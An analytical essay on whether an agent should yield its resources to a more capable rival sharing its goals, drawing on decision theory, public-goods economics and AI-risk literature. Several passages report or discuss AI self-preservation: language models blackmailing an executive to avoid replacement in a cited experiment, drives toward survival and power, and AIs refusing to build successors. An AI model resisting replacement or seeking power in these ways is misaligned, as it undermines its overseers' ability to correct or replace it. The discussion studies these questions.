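# Should an agent hand its resources to a more capable rival that shares its goals?

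## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions according to its preferences, so a person, a company or a computer program can be one. Two agents can share a goal but differ in how well they pursue it. When the less capable one controls money, staff or machines that the other would use better, it has to decide whether to give them up. Game theorists, economists who study delegation and philosophers who study deference have all worked on parts of this decision. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face it too, because AI systems increasingly work alongside others, some of them much more capable.

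Suppose one agent, the holder, has 100 units of computing power, each of which can be used only once, like an hour of machine time. The holder gets 1 unit of the goal from each, and the other agent, the rival, would get 1.5. If the goal is to cure a disease, a unit of the goal could be one patient cured. Then 100 patients recover if the holder keeps its computing power, and 150 recover if it gives everything to the rival. A handover is a transfer of this sort that the holder cannot take back at will. The two agents want the same thing, but they are rivals in the sense that only one of them can use any given hour of machine time.

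On these figures, the handover adds 50 cures. But the case for it depends on several assumptions: that both agents mean the same thing by the goal, that the rival would get 1.5, that it will still pursue the goal once it has the machines, and that the holder has the right to give the machines away.

### Shared goals and self-regarding preferences

Two agents have shared goals if they rank all outcomes in the same order, whoever brings those outcomes about. Two laboratories that each want a disease cured have shared goals, provided each would be just as glad to see the other find the cure. Two political parties that each want "my side to win" describe their goals in the same words but want incompatible outcomes. Kant mocked this kind of harmony in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with a pledge that Francis I of France supposedly gave the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles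 wishes that I wish also" (both wanted Milan).

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for groups of AI systems in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Agents share goals only if they have identical preferences over outcomes, as when two teammates win a prize together or not at all. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have goals that mirror each other, but they do not share a goal.

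A self-regarding preference is one that refers to the agent itself, such as wanting to be the one who succeeds. Philosophers draw a related distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons, terms that Derek Parfit introduced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* quotes Philip Pettit's version, in which a reason is agent-relative if stating it in full requires a pronoun that refers back to the person whose reason it is. This suggests testing whether two agents share a goal by replacing every "I" and "my" with a name and checking whether they still agree. If Charles and Francis each want to rule Milan, their goals become "Charles rules Milan" and "Francis rules Milan", which the two men rank in opposite orders. Two laboratories that want a disease gone still agree, because "the disease is gone" describes the same outcome whichever laboratory says it.

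In most real cases, goals are only partly shared. Two players on a team mainly want to win the match, but each may also care who scores the winning point. Hammond and colleagues think two people rarely share exactly the same objectives, but that this is easier to arrange among AI systems because designers can give several systems the same goal. Systems given identical instructions can still have conflicting goals, though. If two programs are each told to "maximise your own score", their goals clash as soon as both need the same machine.

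A small self-regarding element can reverse the answer in the example. Suppose the holder wants some of the credit, so it counts each of its own cures as 1 and each of the rival's as a half. The rival's 150 cures are then worth 75 to the holder, less than the 100 it could produce itself. It will refuse the handover, though it may still sincerely describe its goal as curing the disease.

Attachment to the resources themselves can be a hidden preference of this kind. An agent that cares only about outcomes values resources only as means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a chess program that usually protects its pawns, and so may seem to care about them, but sacrifices one as soon as doing so makes checkmate more likely. The same entry describes an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would seek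 matter and energy because nearly any goal goes better with more of them. It would also want the future to contain capable agents that make paperclips, and its own survival is only one way to satisfy that wish. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but adds that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, one cannot always rank its options by how much power they give. A handover complicates the matter because the resources an agent gives up still serve its goal, whereas losing resources would usually set that goal back.

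### Utility, expected value and the common-payoff game

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. When an agent does not know which outcome an action will lead to, it can multiply the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. The total is the action's expected value, and in the standard theory a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value.

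Let utility equal the number of cures, and suppose the holder is 80% sure that the rival is as capable and as committed to the goal as it appears. If it isn't, the machines would produce no cures. The expected value of handing them over is then 0.8 × 150 = 120, compared with 100 for keeping them. The two choices are equal when the probability is two-thirds, and below that the holder does better to keep the machines.

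Two agents fully share goals only if they rank all gambles alike, as well as all certain outcomes. Suppose both agents prefer 150 cures to 100 and 100 to none. The rival values each extra cure equally, so its utilities for the three outcomes are 1.5, 1 and 0. The holder places nearly all the value in the first 100 cures, perhaps because those patients would otherwise die and the other 50 have a mild form of the disease, so its utilities are 1.1, 1 and 0. If the holder keeps its resources, it will certainly produce 100 cures, which both agents value at 1. If it hands them over, there is an 80% chance of 150 cures and a 20% chance of none. The rival values the handover at 1.2 and recommends it, but the holder values it at 0.88 and declines, even though they rank the certain outcomes the same way.

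If the two agents share the same goals, they can use a single utility function. Any difference in scale between their utilities doesn't matter, because doubling every utility or adding 10 to each changes no decision, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no temperature. Game theorists call this situation a common-payoff game, in which each outcome gives every player the same payoff.

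The table shows such a game. The holder either hands over its machines or keeps them, and the rival either prepares to receive them or does not. Machines that reach an unprepared rival stand idle. If the rival prepares and nothing arrives, the wasted effort means 10 fewer cures. Each number is the payoff to both agents.

| | Rival prepares | Rival does not prepare |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder hands over** | 150 | 0 |
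| **Holder keeps** | 90 | 100 |

Neither agent can gain at the other's expense in this table, but both can still do badly. If the holder expects the rival to be unprepared, it will keep its machines, and if the rival expects the holder to keep them, it will not prepare. They then end up at 100, although both would prefer 150. They can easily avoid this if they can talk. Hammond and colleagues point out that one agent can announce what it will do and the other can follow, since neither has any reason to lie or deviate.

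Agents that share a goal may still fail to coordinate if they cannot communicate. The same researchers trained one language model on the American convention for making way for emergency vehicles, pulling over to the right, and another on the Indian convention, pulling over to the left. Both models had the same objective, and each had learned a workable way to achieve it. But when paired in simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

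If the agents have self-regarding preferences, so that each counts only the cures it produces with these machines, the top left cell changes from 150 for both to 0 for the holder and 150 for the rival. The rival's announcement that it is ready and able then gives the holder no reason to act, and may be false.

### Four degrees of deference

A holder that recognises its rival as more capable need not give up any of its resources. The mildest form of deference is to take advice. The holder asks the rival how best to use the machines, then decides for itself. If the rival's advantage is a method it can explain, advice alone might raise the holder's yield from 1 to 1.5, and no transfer would be necessary.

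Some advantages are harder to share. The rival may have better judgement about which of two drugs to test but be unable to explain its reasons in a way the holder can follow. The holder can let the rival make that one decision, then carry it out with its own machines. The holder risks the result of one test and learns something about the rival's judgement that it can use for the next.

The third degree is lending. The rival operates the machines itself, within limits that the holder sets, which makes sense if the rival's advantage lies in speed or skill. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising AI agents, includes permissions that cover only some actions or resources, permissions that apply only under stated conditions, and permissions that expire. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example in which Alice allows her software agent to trade up to $50,000 between two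 set times, after which the permission lapses automatically.

The last degree, an irrevocable handover, is the hardest to justify. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats reversibility as one of the features that should govern how an agent delegates a task. Making a financial trade or deleting a database calls for stricter safeguards than drafting an email. Another feature is how easily the delegator can check the result. A mathematical proof needs little trust because a machine can verify it, while open-ended research needs a great deal. Handing over all of one's resources does poorly by both standards. The results are hard to check because the handover covers the present task and every later one, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, and the holder no longer has the means to respond to a bad result.

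Losing that response lowers the expected number of cures. Suppose the holder is only 60% sure that the rival is sound, and that the machines would again yield nothing if it is not. Handing everything over immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 150 = 90 cures, so keeping the machines, which yields 100, is better. Now suppose the holder lends 10 units first and watches what happens. If the rival is sound, those 10 yield 15 cures, the holder hands over the other 90, which yield 135, and the total is 150. If the rival is unsound, the holder loses the 10 units and gets 90 cures from the rest. The expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 90 = 126 cures, which is higher than either alternative.

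That calculation overstates the case for lending because it assumes that the delay does no harm and that a trial with 10 units will show whether the rival shares the holder's goals. A rival with other aims might behave well with 10 to obtain the other 90. And if a much more capable borrower could refuse to return the machines, the holder has in effect handed them over, even if the agreement calls it a loan.

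### Where the question arises, and four answers

The clearest cases come from teams of AI agents working on one task for one principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. Hammond and colleagues give several reasons a principal might deploy many agents: parts of the task may have to happen at the same time in different places, the whole task might be too complex for a single agent, or the principal may want the others to carry on if one fails. Agents in such a team can come close to fully sharing their goals, and a weaker one may well hold a budget or a set of machines that a stronger one could use.

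Companies with similar stated missions fit the question less closely, because each also has owners, staff and a reputation to consider. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. An AI system may also face its own successor, and its response can depend on what it considers itself to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) found that models trained to identify with their goal approved their replacement by an identical system 95% of the time, compared with 47% for models without this training.

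In many of these cases, the holder is itself somebody's agent. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when the party carrying out a task has different motives from the party that assigned it. A handover can create this problem twice, because the holder may not be doing what its principal would want, and it then depends on a rival it cannot dismiss.

There are four competing positions on what the holder should do. The first is that it should hand over its resources whenever the rival would achieve more of the shared goal with them. The second is that it should keep its resources and help the rival only in ways it can withdraw. The third is that the two agents should merge, so that one agent controls both sets of resources and pursues an agreed objective, or that the holder should hand over its resources only on conditions that bind the rival afterwards. The fourth is that the choice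 belongs to the two agents' principals, so the holder should leave it to them.

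## The case for yielding

A holder that shares its rival's goal values an hour of machine time only for the cures it produces. Moving one hour to the rival adds half a cure, which both agents count as a gain. The same is true for all 100 hours if the rival's yield stays at 1.5 cures per hour however many hours it receives.

The holder needs no generosity to make the transfer and has no claim to compensation, because the 150 cures are already what it wants. It should also be willing to accept some loss to make the transfer happen. If moving the machines wasted a fifth of the hours, the remaining 80 would still yield 120 cures. The holder would do better to keep its machines only if the move wasted more than a third of the hours.

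A single agent follows the same rule when it divides resources among its own parts. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) calls this the resource balance principle in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If a little more memory or processing time would add more expected utility in one part of a system than in the others, the system should shift resources to that part until an extra unit would add the same utility everywhere. A well-designed chess program, for example, would not leave memory with the weaker of its two search routines just because that routine had it first. Two agents with the same utility function face the same problem as two parts of one system.

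### Survival and resources as means

Much of the literature on AI risk seems to count against yielding. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would try to survive and to acquire resources. As Tarsney puts the point about survival, a living agent has at least some power to pursue its goals and would lose all of it by dying. An agent that gives away everything it controls appears to act against both aims.

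An agent that values survival and resources only as means to a goal can have reason to give them up. Suppose a power cut leaves enough electricity for one laboratory, and the holder would produce 100 cures with it while the rival would produce 150. A holder that wants to survive only so that it can cure people should let the rival have the electricity. Handing over resources can likewise do as much for the goal as acquiring more. An hour of the rival's machine time achieves as much as an hour and a half of the holder's, so giving the rival 100 hours helps the goal as much as finding another 50 for the holder.

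Bostrom argues that for a software agent that can copy itself or move to another machine, preserving one particular copy "need not be an important instrumental value". Keeping its final goals intact matters more, because any successor with those goals will act as the agent would have wanted. If the rival really shares the holder's goals, then the goals the holder most needs to preserve will survive the handover.

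*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies another gap in the argument that AI systems will protect themselves. Self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its goals and still conflict with others, such as respect for what people want. Predicting that the agent will try to survive therefore requires knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. The argument has a similar gap even when the agent has only one goal, if a more capable rival shares it. Keeping control of its resources serves that goal better than letting them go to waste, but worse than letting the rival use them.

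Omohundro's best-known example shows how easy it is to assume a self-regarding preference without noticing. A chess robot that wants to win as many games as possible will resist being unplugged, because it cannot win games once it is off. That follows if the robot counts only its own wins. If it wanted good chess to be played, no matter by whom, it would have a reason to let its owners unplug it and use the socket for a stronger player.

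Omohundro gives one reason for self-preservation that still holds when the wording changes. He argues that even a system with many copies will usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs. This counts against yielding, but a holder can trust itself a good deal more than it trusts the rival and still have reason to yield. If the holder is 90% sure that it will stay committed to the goal, and an uncommitted agent produces no cures, keeping 100 hours has an expected value of 90 cures. Handing over the hours does better if the holder is more than 60% sure of the rival's commitment, since 0.6 × 150 is also 90.

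Existing AI systems do not always follow this logic. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 language models the job of handling email at a fictional company. Each model found messages saying that an executive would replace it later that day, along with evidence that the executive was having an affair. In one version, the emails described the replacement as more capable, with the same priorities. A model that cared only about doing the job well should have welcomed the change, yet some models blackmailed the executive.

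The experiment is weaker evidence about shared goals than it may seem, because in that version the researchers gave the models no particular objective that a better successor could advance. They also wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid replacement. The experiment does show that a system can resist replacement even when its instructions give it no reason to. Training can change this. In 2026, the company reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in the evaluation, whereas the earlier Claude Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time. Whether an AI system would yield to a better one seems to depend heavily on how its developers trained it, and cannot be inferred from the fact that survival is useful.

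### What agents with the same values save

The argument so far has counted only what each agent produces, but agents that work together also spend effort bargaining, checking each other's work and guarding against being misled. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that most of this effort is due to differences in values, and that copies of a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most kinds of human work, would avoid it.

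He begins with the size of companies. A large company can spread its fixed costs over more sales, which favours growth. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so most companies stop growing at a certain size. Managers have to monitor employees who may prefer an easier life to a higher profit. Employees spend time impressing their superiors, and departments hide information that might lead to budget cuts.

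Hidden information can also prevent trades that would benefit everyone. Suppose a seller can make a device for $10, and one buyer values it at $30 and another at $60. If the seller knew this, it could charge each buyer slightly less than the device was worth to them and sell two. But neither buyer will admit the true figure, because the seller would raise the price. A seller that must set a single price makes a profit of $50 by charging $60 and selling one device, but only $40 by charging $30 and selling two. The first buyer therefore goes without a device they value at more than it costs to make. Wei Dai wrote that copies of one AI would not have this problem, because they could ask each other and expect an honest answer.

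In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai took this argument to its extreme. Considering only how much an economy produces, he saw no reason why it would not be best for copies of one AGI to control everything. He thought some countries might put all their productive resources under a single AGI to outcompete the rest. But output is not all that matters. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the argument should mainly increase concern about stable authoritarian regimes, in which a government holds that much power and its people no longer control it.

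Shah also doubted that differences in values were the main obstacle. In his experience of large companies, his aims had not conflicted with the company's, but its plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might take so much effort that even perfectly aligned workers would do better to keep working with only a partial understanding of it.

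Wei Dai answered with what the economist Robin Hanson calls the divisions model, in which each division runs like a separate company and a chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating them would add value. Nobody needs to know the whole plan, and the divisions can still charge each other efficient prices. Shah worried that the divisions would no longer face competition, so people might not notice when one was doing badly, though he guessed that the effect was small. Shah ended up more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt companies significantly more than the other problems do. Wei Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had remarked that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and Wei Dai could not find where Hanson explained what else was needed.

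Shared values make a handover safe, but they also make the alternatives safe. If agents with the same values can share information honestly and without spending any resources, the holder needs only the rival's advice and can keep its machines. In the divisions model, too, resources stay where they are.

The handover's advantage comes from Shah's point about communication. Suppose the rival has to spend so long explaining each experiment that 0.2 cures' worth of work is lost for every hour the holder runs its machines. Following instructions then yields 1.3 cures an hour, compared with 1.5 if the rival runs the machines itself. The holder should hand over the machines because transferring them loses less work than explaining the plan. But a handover can also lose work. If the holder knows its machines' faults and the rival would lose 0.6 cures an hour learning about them, the rival's yield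 drops to 0.9, and the holder should keep the machines.

Wei Dai was writing about copies of one system, which have the same values because they are the same program. If two agents were built by different people and merely describe their goals in the same words, neither can assume the other will answer honestly.

### When each agent also wants something for itself

Few agents care only about the shared goal. Two laboratories may both want patients cured, regardless of who pays for the cure, while each also wants comfortable offices for its own staff. Economists would call the offices private consumption and the cures a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone, whoever provides it, without one person's benefit reducing another's. The rival can spend whatever it receives on its own offices, which seems to defeat the case for yielding.

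Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that when equally productive people contribute to the same public good, moving income between them does not change how much of it they provide together. Economists call this Warr's neutrality theorem.

Suppose, for example, that each agent's utility is ln(private consumption) + ln(total public good), where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so each agent wants some of both. When an agent consumes *x* and the total public good is *G*, extra private consumption adds utility at a rate of 1/*x*, and extra public good adds it at a rate of 1/*G*. If a unit of the good costs 1, an agent that contributes will adjust its spending until the two rates are equal, which means *x* = *G*.

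Suppose the holder has an income of 100 and the rival has 80. Each consumes *G* privately, and together they spend another *G* on the public good, so 3*G* = 180 and *G* = 60. The holder contributes 40 and the rival 20. If the holder gives the rival 20, their total income is still 180, so each still consumes 60 and they still spend 60 on the public good. The only change is that the holder now contributes 20 and the rival 40.

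Warr's proof does not need logarithms or agents with the same tastes. For each contributor, private spending depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up everyone's budgets therefore gives one equation that determines the amount of the good from total income, however that income is divided. The theorem requires that there is only one such public good, that everyone pays the same price for it, and that everyone whose income changes was already contributing and loses no more than they contributed. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that larger transfers can change who contributes, and then the total changes as well.

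*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment in which people came fairly close to the prediction. When the experiment unexpectedly moved income between members of a group, groups' total contributions were consistent with the theorem. But individuals tended to adjust their contributions by less than the theory predicts, so in any one pair the changes in contributions may not match a gift exactly.

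The theorem implies that a handover between partly selfish agents is pointless only when everyone can provide the good at the same cost. A more capable rival can, by definition, provide it more cheaply. Buchholz and Konrad (1995), in *Strategic Transfers and Private Provision of Public-Goods*, studied two agents that differ in this way. The agents first decide whether to give each other money, and then each decides how much to contribute. Buchholz and Konrad found that the agent with the higher costs has good reason to give the other a large sum of money without attaching any conditions.

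Suppose the utility function is the same, but a unit of the public good costs the holder 2 and the rival 1. The holder has an income of 120 and the rival has 60. A unit of money now buys the holder only half a unit of the good, so the holder balances its spending when its private consumption is 2*G*. The rival still consumes *G*.

Before any transfer, the holder spends 2*G* on itself and 2 for each unit of the good it contributes, so its income of 120 pays for 60 − *G* units. The rival spends *G* on itself and can also contribute 60 − *G*. Adding the two contributions gives *G* = 120 − 2*G*, so *G* = 40. Each agent contributes 20 units, and the holder spends 80 on itself while the rival spends 40.

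Now suppose the holder first gives the rival an amount *T*. The holder's contribution becomes 60 − *T*/2 − *G*, and the rival's becomes 60 + *T* − *G*. Adding them gives *G* = 40 + *T*/6, so the public good rises with the size of the gift. Both agents' private consumption rises too, because it is still 2*G* for the holder and *G* for the rival. Substituting this value of *G* into the holder's contribution gives 20 − 2*T*/3, which reaches zero when *T* = 30. At that point the public good is 45, and the agents consume 90 and 45.

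| Holder gives | Holder provides | Rival provides | Total public good | Holder consumes | Rival consumes | Holder's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 8.07 |
| 15 | 10 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 85 | 42.5 | 8.19 |
| 30 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 8.31 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 8.19 |

The holder can give away 30 and end up with more to spend on itself because it no longer spends 40 on its 20 units of the public good. The rival can produce those units for 20, which saves 20 in all. Of that saving, 10 goes to the holder's private consumption, 5 to the rival's, and 5 to extra units of the good.

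The holder stops at 30 because it has no contributions left to cut. Any further gift would come out of its own consumption, and the rival, now the only contributor, would spend half of it on itself. The holder would therefore have to give 2 to get one more unit of the good, the same amount it would spend to produce a unit alone. With 90 to spend on itself and 45 units of the good, it prefers to keep the money. The last row of the table shows that a gift of 60 would raise the public good to 60 but leave the holder worse off than a gift of 30. A holder with no private wants would give all 120, and the rival would then provide 90 units.

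In this example, the rival receives 30 and chooses to increase its spending on the public good by 25, because it wants the good too and can see that the holder is no longer paying for any. Buchholz and Konrad describe the less productive agent as a Stackelberg leader, a player that moves first and shapes the other's response. By giving its money away before contributions begin, the holder leaves the rival to provide the good. Buchholz and Konrad also found that the two agents typically specialise fully, as they do here, where the rival provides all of the good.

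The result extends beyond two agents. Ley (1997), in *Public-Good Productivity Differentials and Non-Cooperative Public-Good Provision*, started from the Rotten Spouse Theorem of Konrad and the economist Kjell Lommerud. They showed that if one spouse earns more easily and the other is better at producing something both enjoy at home, even a completely selfish earner gains by giving the other some income. Ley proved that with any number of agents, if each agent's costs stay constant, a small transfer from a less productive contributor to a more productive one increases the public good and makes everyone better off.

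The rival might still turn the money down. Konrad, Buchholz and Lommerud (1997), in *Stackelberg leadership and transfers in private provision of public goods*, studied a case in which one agent contributes first and the other follows. The follower may gain by giving money to the first agent even if neither is more productive. The first agent will accept if each then chooses its own contribution. But it will refuse the gift, if it can, when the two are going to negotiate a joint plan and would fall back on those separate contributions if the talks failed. A holder that plans to negotiate a merger with its rival, for example, cannot assume that the rival will welcome a transfer beforehand.

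A more serious difficulty arises when the rival is poor. If total income is still 180 but the holder starts with all of it, the holder spends 90 on itself and 90 on the public good, which buys 45 units. If the holder then gives the rival a little money, the rival spends all of it privately, because an agent with almost no private consumption gets far more utility from another unit of that than from another unit of a good it already enjoys. The rival starts to contribute only when its private consumption matches the total public good, which happens once it has received 36. By then the holder has 144 left and spends half of it on the good, so the good has fallen from 45 units to 36.

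Larger gifts reverse the decline, but slowly. The holder has to give away 90, half of everything it owns, to bring the public good back to 45. It then consumes 90, as it did at the start, so it has gained nothing even though the rival is twice as productive. The rival is much better off, but the shared goal has not advanced. Because the rival keeps half of what it receives, the holder can gain only if the rival is more than twice as productive as the holder.

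Ley saw the same problem in climate policy. In 1997, he expected that India could cut carbon emissions more cheaply than Germany but was probably too poor to spend much on it. Rich countries would have had to transfer very large sums before India put any of the money towards lower emissions. He thought giving India technology that let it produce the same output with less pollution would probably be more effective. Some rich countries and companies were already paying for particular projects abroad instead of giving money without conditions. For example, a joint venture between Norway and Mexico replaced small electric appliances in Mexican homes.

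## The case for keeping resources

### Doubt about the rival's goals

A handover is risky because the rival may not share the holder's goals. If the probability that it does is *p*, and a rival with other goals would produce no cures, the expected value of a handover is 150*p* cures. As before, that exceeds the 100 cures from keeping the units only if *p* is greater than 2/3.

A rival with other goals might also do harm. Suppose it would use each unit to prevent one cure, perhaps by selling patients a useless treatment in place of one that works. The expected value is now 150*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 250*p* − 100, which exceeds 100 only if *p* is greater than 0.8. If each unit prevented ten cures, the holder would need to be about 96% sure.

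Yielding to a more capable rival isn't always safer. Suppose the rival would get 10 cures from each unit instead of 1.5. If a rival with the wrong goals would only waste the resources, the holder should yield when the chance that their goals match is above 10%. But a rival this skilled may be equally capable of harm. If, with the wrong goals, it would undo 10 cures with each unit, the threshold rises to 55%. The threshold stays above 50% however capable the rival is, as long as its capacity for harm grows at the same rate.

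Those who favour yielding can reply that the holder should count only the harm its own units make possible. If the rival already has enough machines to flood the market with its useless treatment, another 100 may add little to the damage, and the threshold falls back towards 2/3. The calculation also assumes that goals are either shared or not, but small differences between them may do little harm. Sometimes the holder will be more than 80% sure that the rival shares its goals, for instance when both agents run the same software and serve the same principal.

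### Gans's reluctant paperclip maker

Even an agent that creates its own rival may have reason to hesitate. Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) models an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which can switch on other AIs to help. If it switches on a more powerful AI, that AI could take its resources, so its decision is much like that of an agent choosing whether to hand its resources over.

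In Gans's model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has, and the paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and that only an AI that specialises in gaining power can do so at the fastest rate. To gain power, the paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on a specialist whose only goal is power.

Gans says that an agent faces a control problem if the AI it switches on has different interests, is more powerful, and wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker have. This specialist meets all three conditions. It would take the paperclip AI's resources and spend them on gaining more power, leaving nothing for paperclips. Without the specialist, the paperclip AI can make at least a few paperclips, so it leaves the specialist switched off. The paperclip AI's human makers should have worried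 about switching it on for the same reason. The paperclip AI would still use an AI that specialises in research, because that AI would have no power to take anything.

If the paperclip AI can copy its goal exactly, its interests and the specialist's no longer differ. Gans's first assumption also fails, to the extent that it gives every specialist a narrower goal of its own. The second assumption still holds, because an AI can be an expert at gaining power and still want paperclips. The specialist would still be stronger and might still take everything, but the paperclip AI would not object if this produced more paperclips. This is true only if the copied goal does not refer to the AI that holds it, as a goal of making the paperclips itself would.

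Gans considered whether the paperclip AI could avoid the problem by writing the specialist's goals, for example by telling it to gather power and pass on the proceeds. He thought a conflict would probably return, because the specialist could never be certain it had gathered enough. Instead of switching itself off, it might go on using resources that could have become paperclips. But this conflict arises because the specialist has been given a task without the goal behind it. If it wanted paperclips itself, it would stop gathering power once using the resources directly would make more of them.

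### Salib's argument against self-improvement

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib reached a similar conclusion without relying on specialists. He argued that an AI able to build a better version of itself would find it about as hard to pass its goals on to that version as people find it to give their goals to an AI.

A system can learn goals that differ from the objective its designers wrote down. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected them all, although half were useless. An AI like this could copy its written objective into a successor without passing on what it had learned to value. In Salib's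 example, an AI trained to make paperclips comes to value bending metal, while its more efficient successor, trained on the same objective, comes to value casting it.

Copying the whole system would also copy its learned goals, but Salib expects many of those goals to be self-regarding. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, because it would learn very little from a reward every time anyone in the world made a paperclip. If an AI wants to make the paperclips itself, an exact copy would compete with it for metal.

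Salib predicted that AI systems would recognise this danger before they could solve it, and would want progress to pause at roughly human level. But the argument doesn't apply to goals that two agents really share. In a footnote, Salib grants that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a stronger system perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. The argument therefore gives a holder reason to set *p* low, even for a rival trained on the same objective, but no reason to keep the machines once *p* is high.

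People disagree about how likely a more capable successor is to share an AI's goals. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim urged future AI systems not to help build their successors, partly because the companies that train those successors will try to choose their goals. One commenter replied that an AI as good at research as the best humans would probably find fairly easy ways to become more capable without changing its values too much. For example, it could design new lessons for itself, or study and alter its own program.

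Theory partly supports each side. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) found that an AI with limited knowledge can modify itself without losing its original goals, but an AI that optimises imperfectly may drift away from them exponentially. Results like this concern idealised agents, and the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether systems built on language models would keep their goals through many rounds of revision.

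Another commenter thought that AIs would face the same pressure as people, because if one refuses to build its successor, a competitor's AI will go ahead anyway. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer analysed this pressure as a game. Two parties each decide whether to start a process of AI self-improvement, which brings a benefit of 1 to whoever starts it and expected damage of *r* to both. If *r* is 1.5 and two processes do twice the damage of one, each party should hold back whatever the other does, because starting adds 1.5 to its expected damage and brings a benefit of only 1.

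The answer changes if one process would do as much damage as two. A party that holds back while the other goes ahead then gets −1.5, but it gets −0.5 if it joins in. Conitzer compares this to two people sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Once one of them lights candles, the other might as well light some too, though both would be better off if neither did.

The comparison gives weaker support for yielding than it might seem to. If someone else will supply a dangerous rival with machines, the holder prevents no harm by refusing, but it still gets 100 cures from its own machines. Conitzer's cautious party, by contrast, gets nothing for its restraint.

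### Diminishing returns

So far, the rival has produced 1.5 cures per unit, however many units it had. But the first units often do the most good, because an agent tries its best ideas first. Suppose the holder's output is the square root of the number of units it uses, and the rival's is 1.5 times the square root of the number it uses. If each has 100 units and the holder transfers none, they produce 10 + 15 = 25 cures.

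If the holder gives the rival *t* units, total output is √(100 − *t*) + 1.5√(100 + *t*). Total output is highest when transferring another unit would add as much to the rival's output as it took from the holder's. Setting the two rates equal gives √(100 + *t*) = 1.5√(100 − *t*). Squaring both sides gives 100 + *t* = 2.25(100 − *t*), so *t* is about 38.

| Units given | Holder's output | Rival's output | Total |
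|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| 38 | 7.9 | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| 71 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

The best transfer raises output by only 2%, while giving everything lowers it by 15%. Giving everything would be better than giving nothing only if the rival were more than about 2.4 times as productive as the holder, and even then a partial transfer would be better.

Supporters of yielding can accept all this, since Omohundro's resource balance principle also recommends moving units only until the two rates are equal. They can add that if returns diminish simply because large laboratories are hard to run, the rival could use the holder's 100 units to open a second laboratory as good as its first, which might be easy for an AI that can copy itself. The two laboratories would produce 15 each, for a total of 30, which is more than in any row of the table.

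Returns may instead diminish because the easy discoveries run out for everyone. Both agents then draw on the same stock of discoveries, so all the resources should still go to whichever agent gets more from each unit. The argument for splitting the resources is strongest when the holder has something the rival can't take over or duplicate, such as staff who would refuse to move or a different line of research.

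### Two attempts at the same goal

A different line of research is especially valuable when only one project needs to succeed. Suppose the holder's project has a 0.5 chance of finding a cure and the rival's has a 0.6 chance. If the projects are independent, both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8. Handing over the resources is worthwhile only if it raises the rival's chance from 0.6 to more than 0.8.

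*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel projects when the advance is large, the best approach is uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs $100 million and 50 months.

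With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance of at least one good design rises to 64%, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the time to 50.8 months. Scherer adds that the air force could try designs one after another and stop at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this would cost $80.4 million on average but take 65.7 months.

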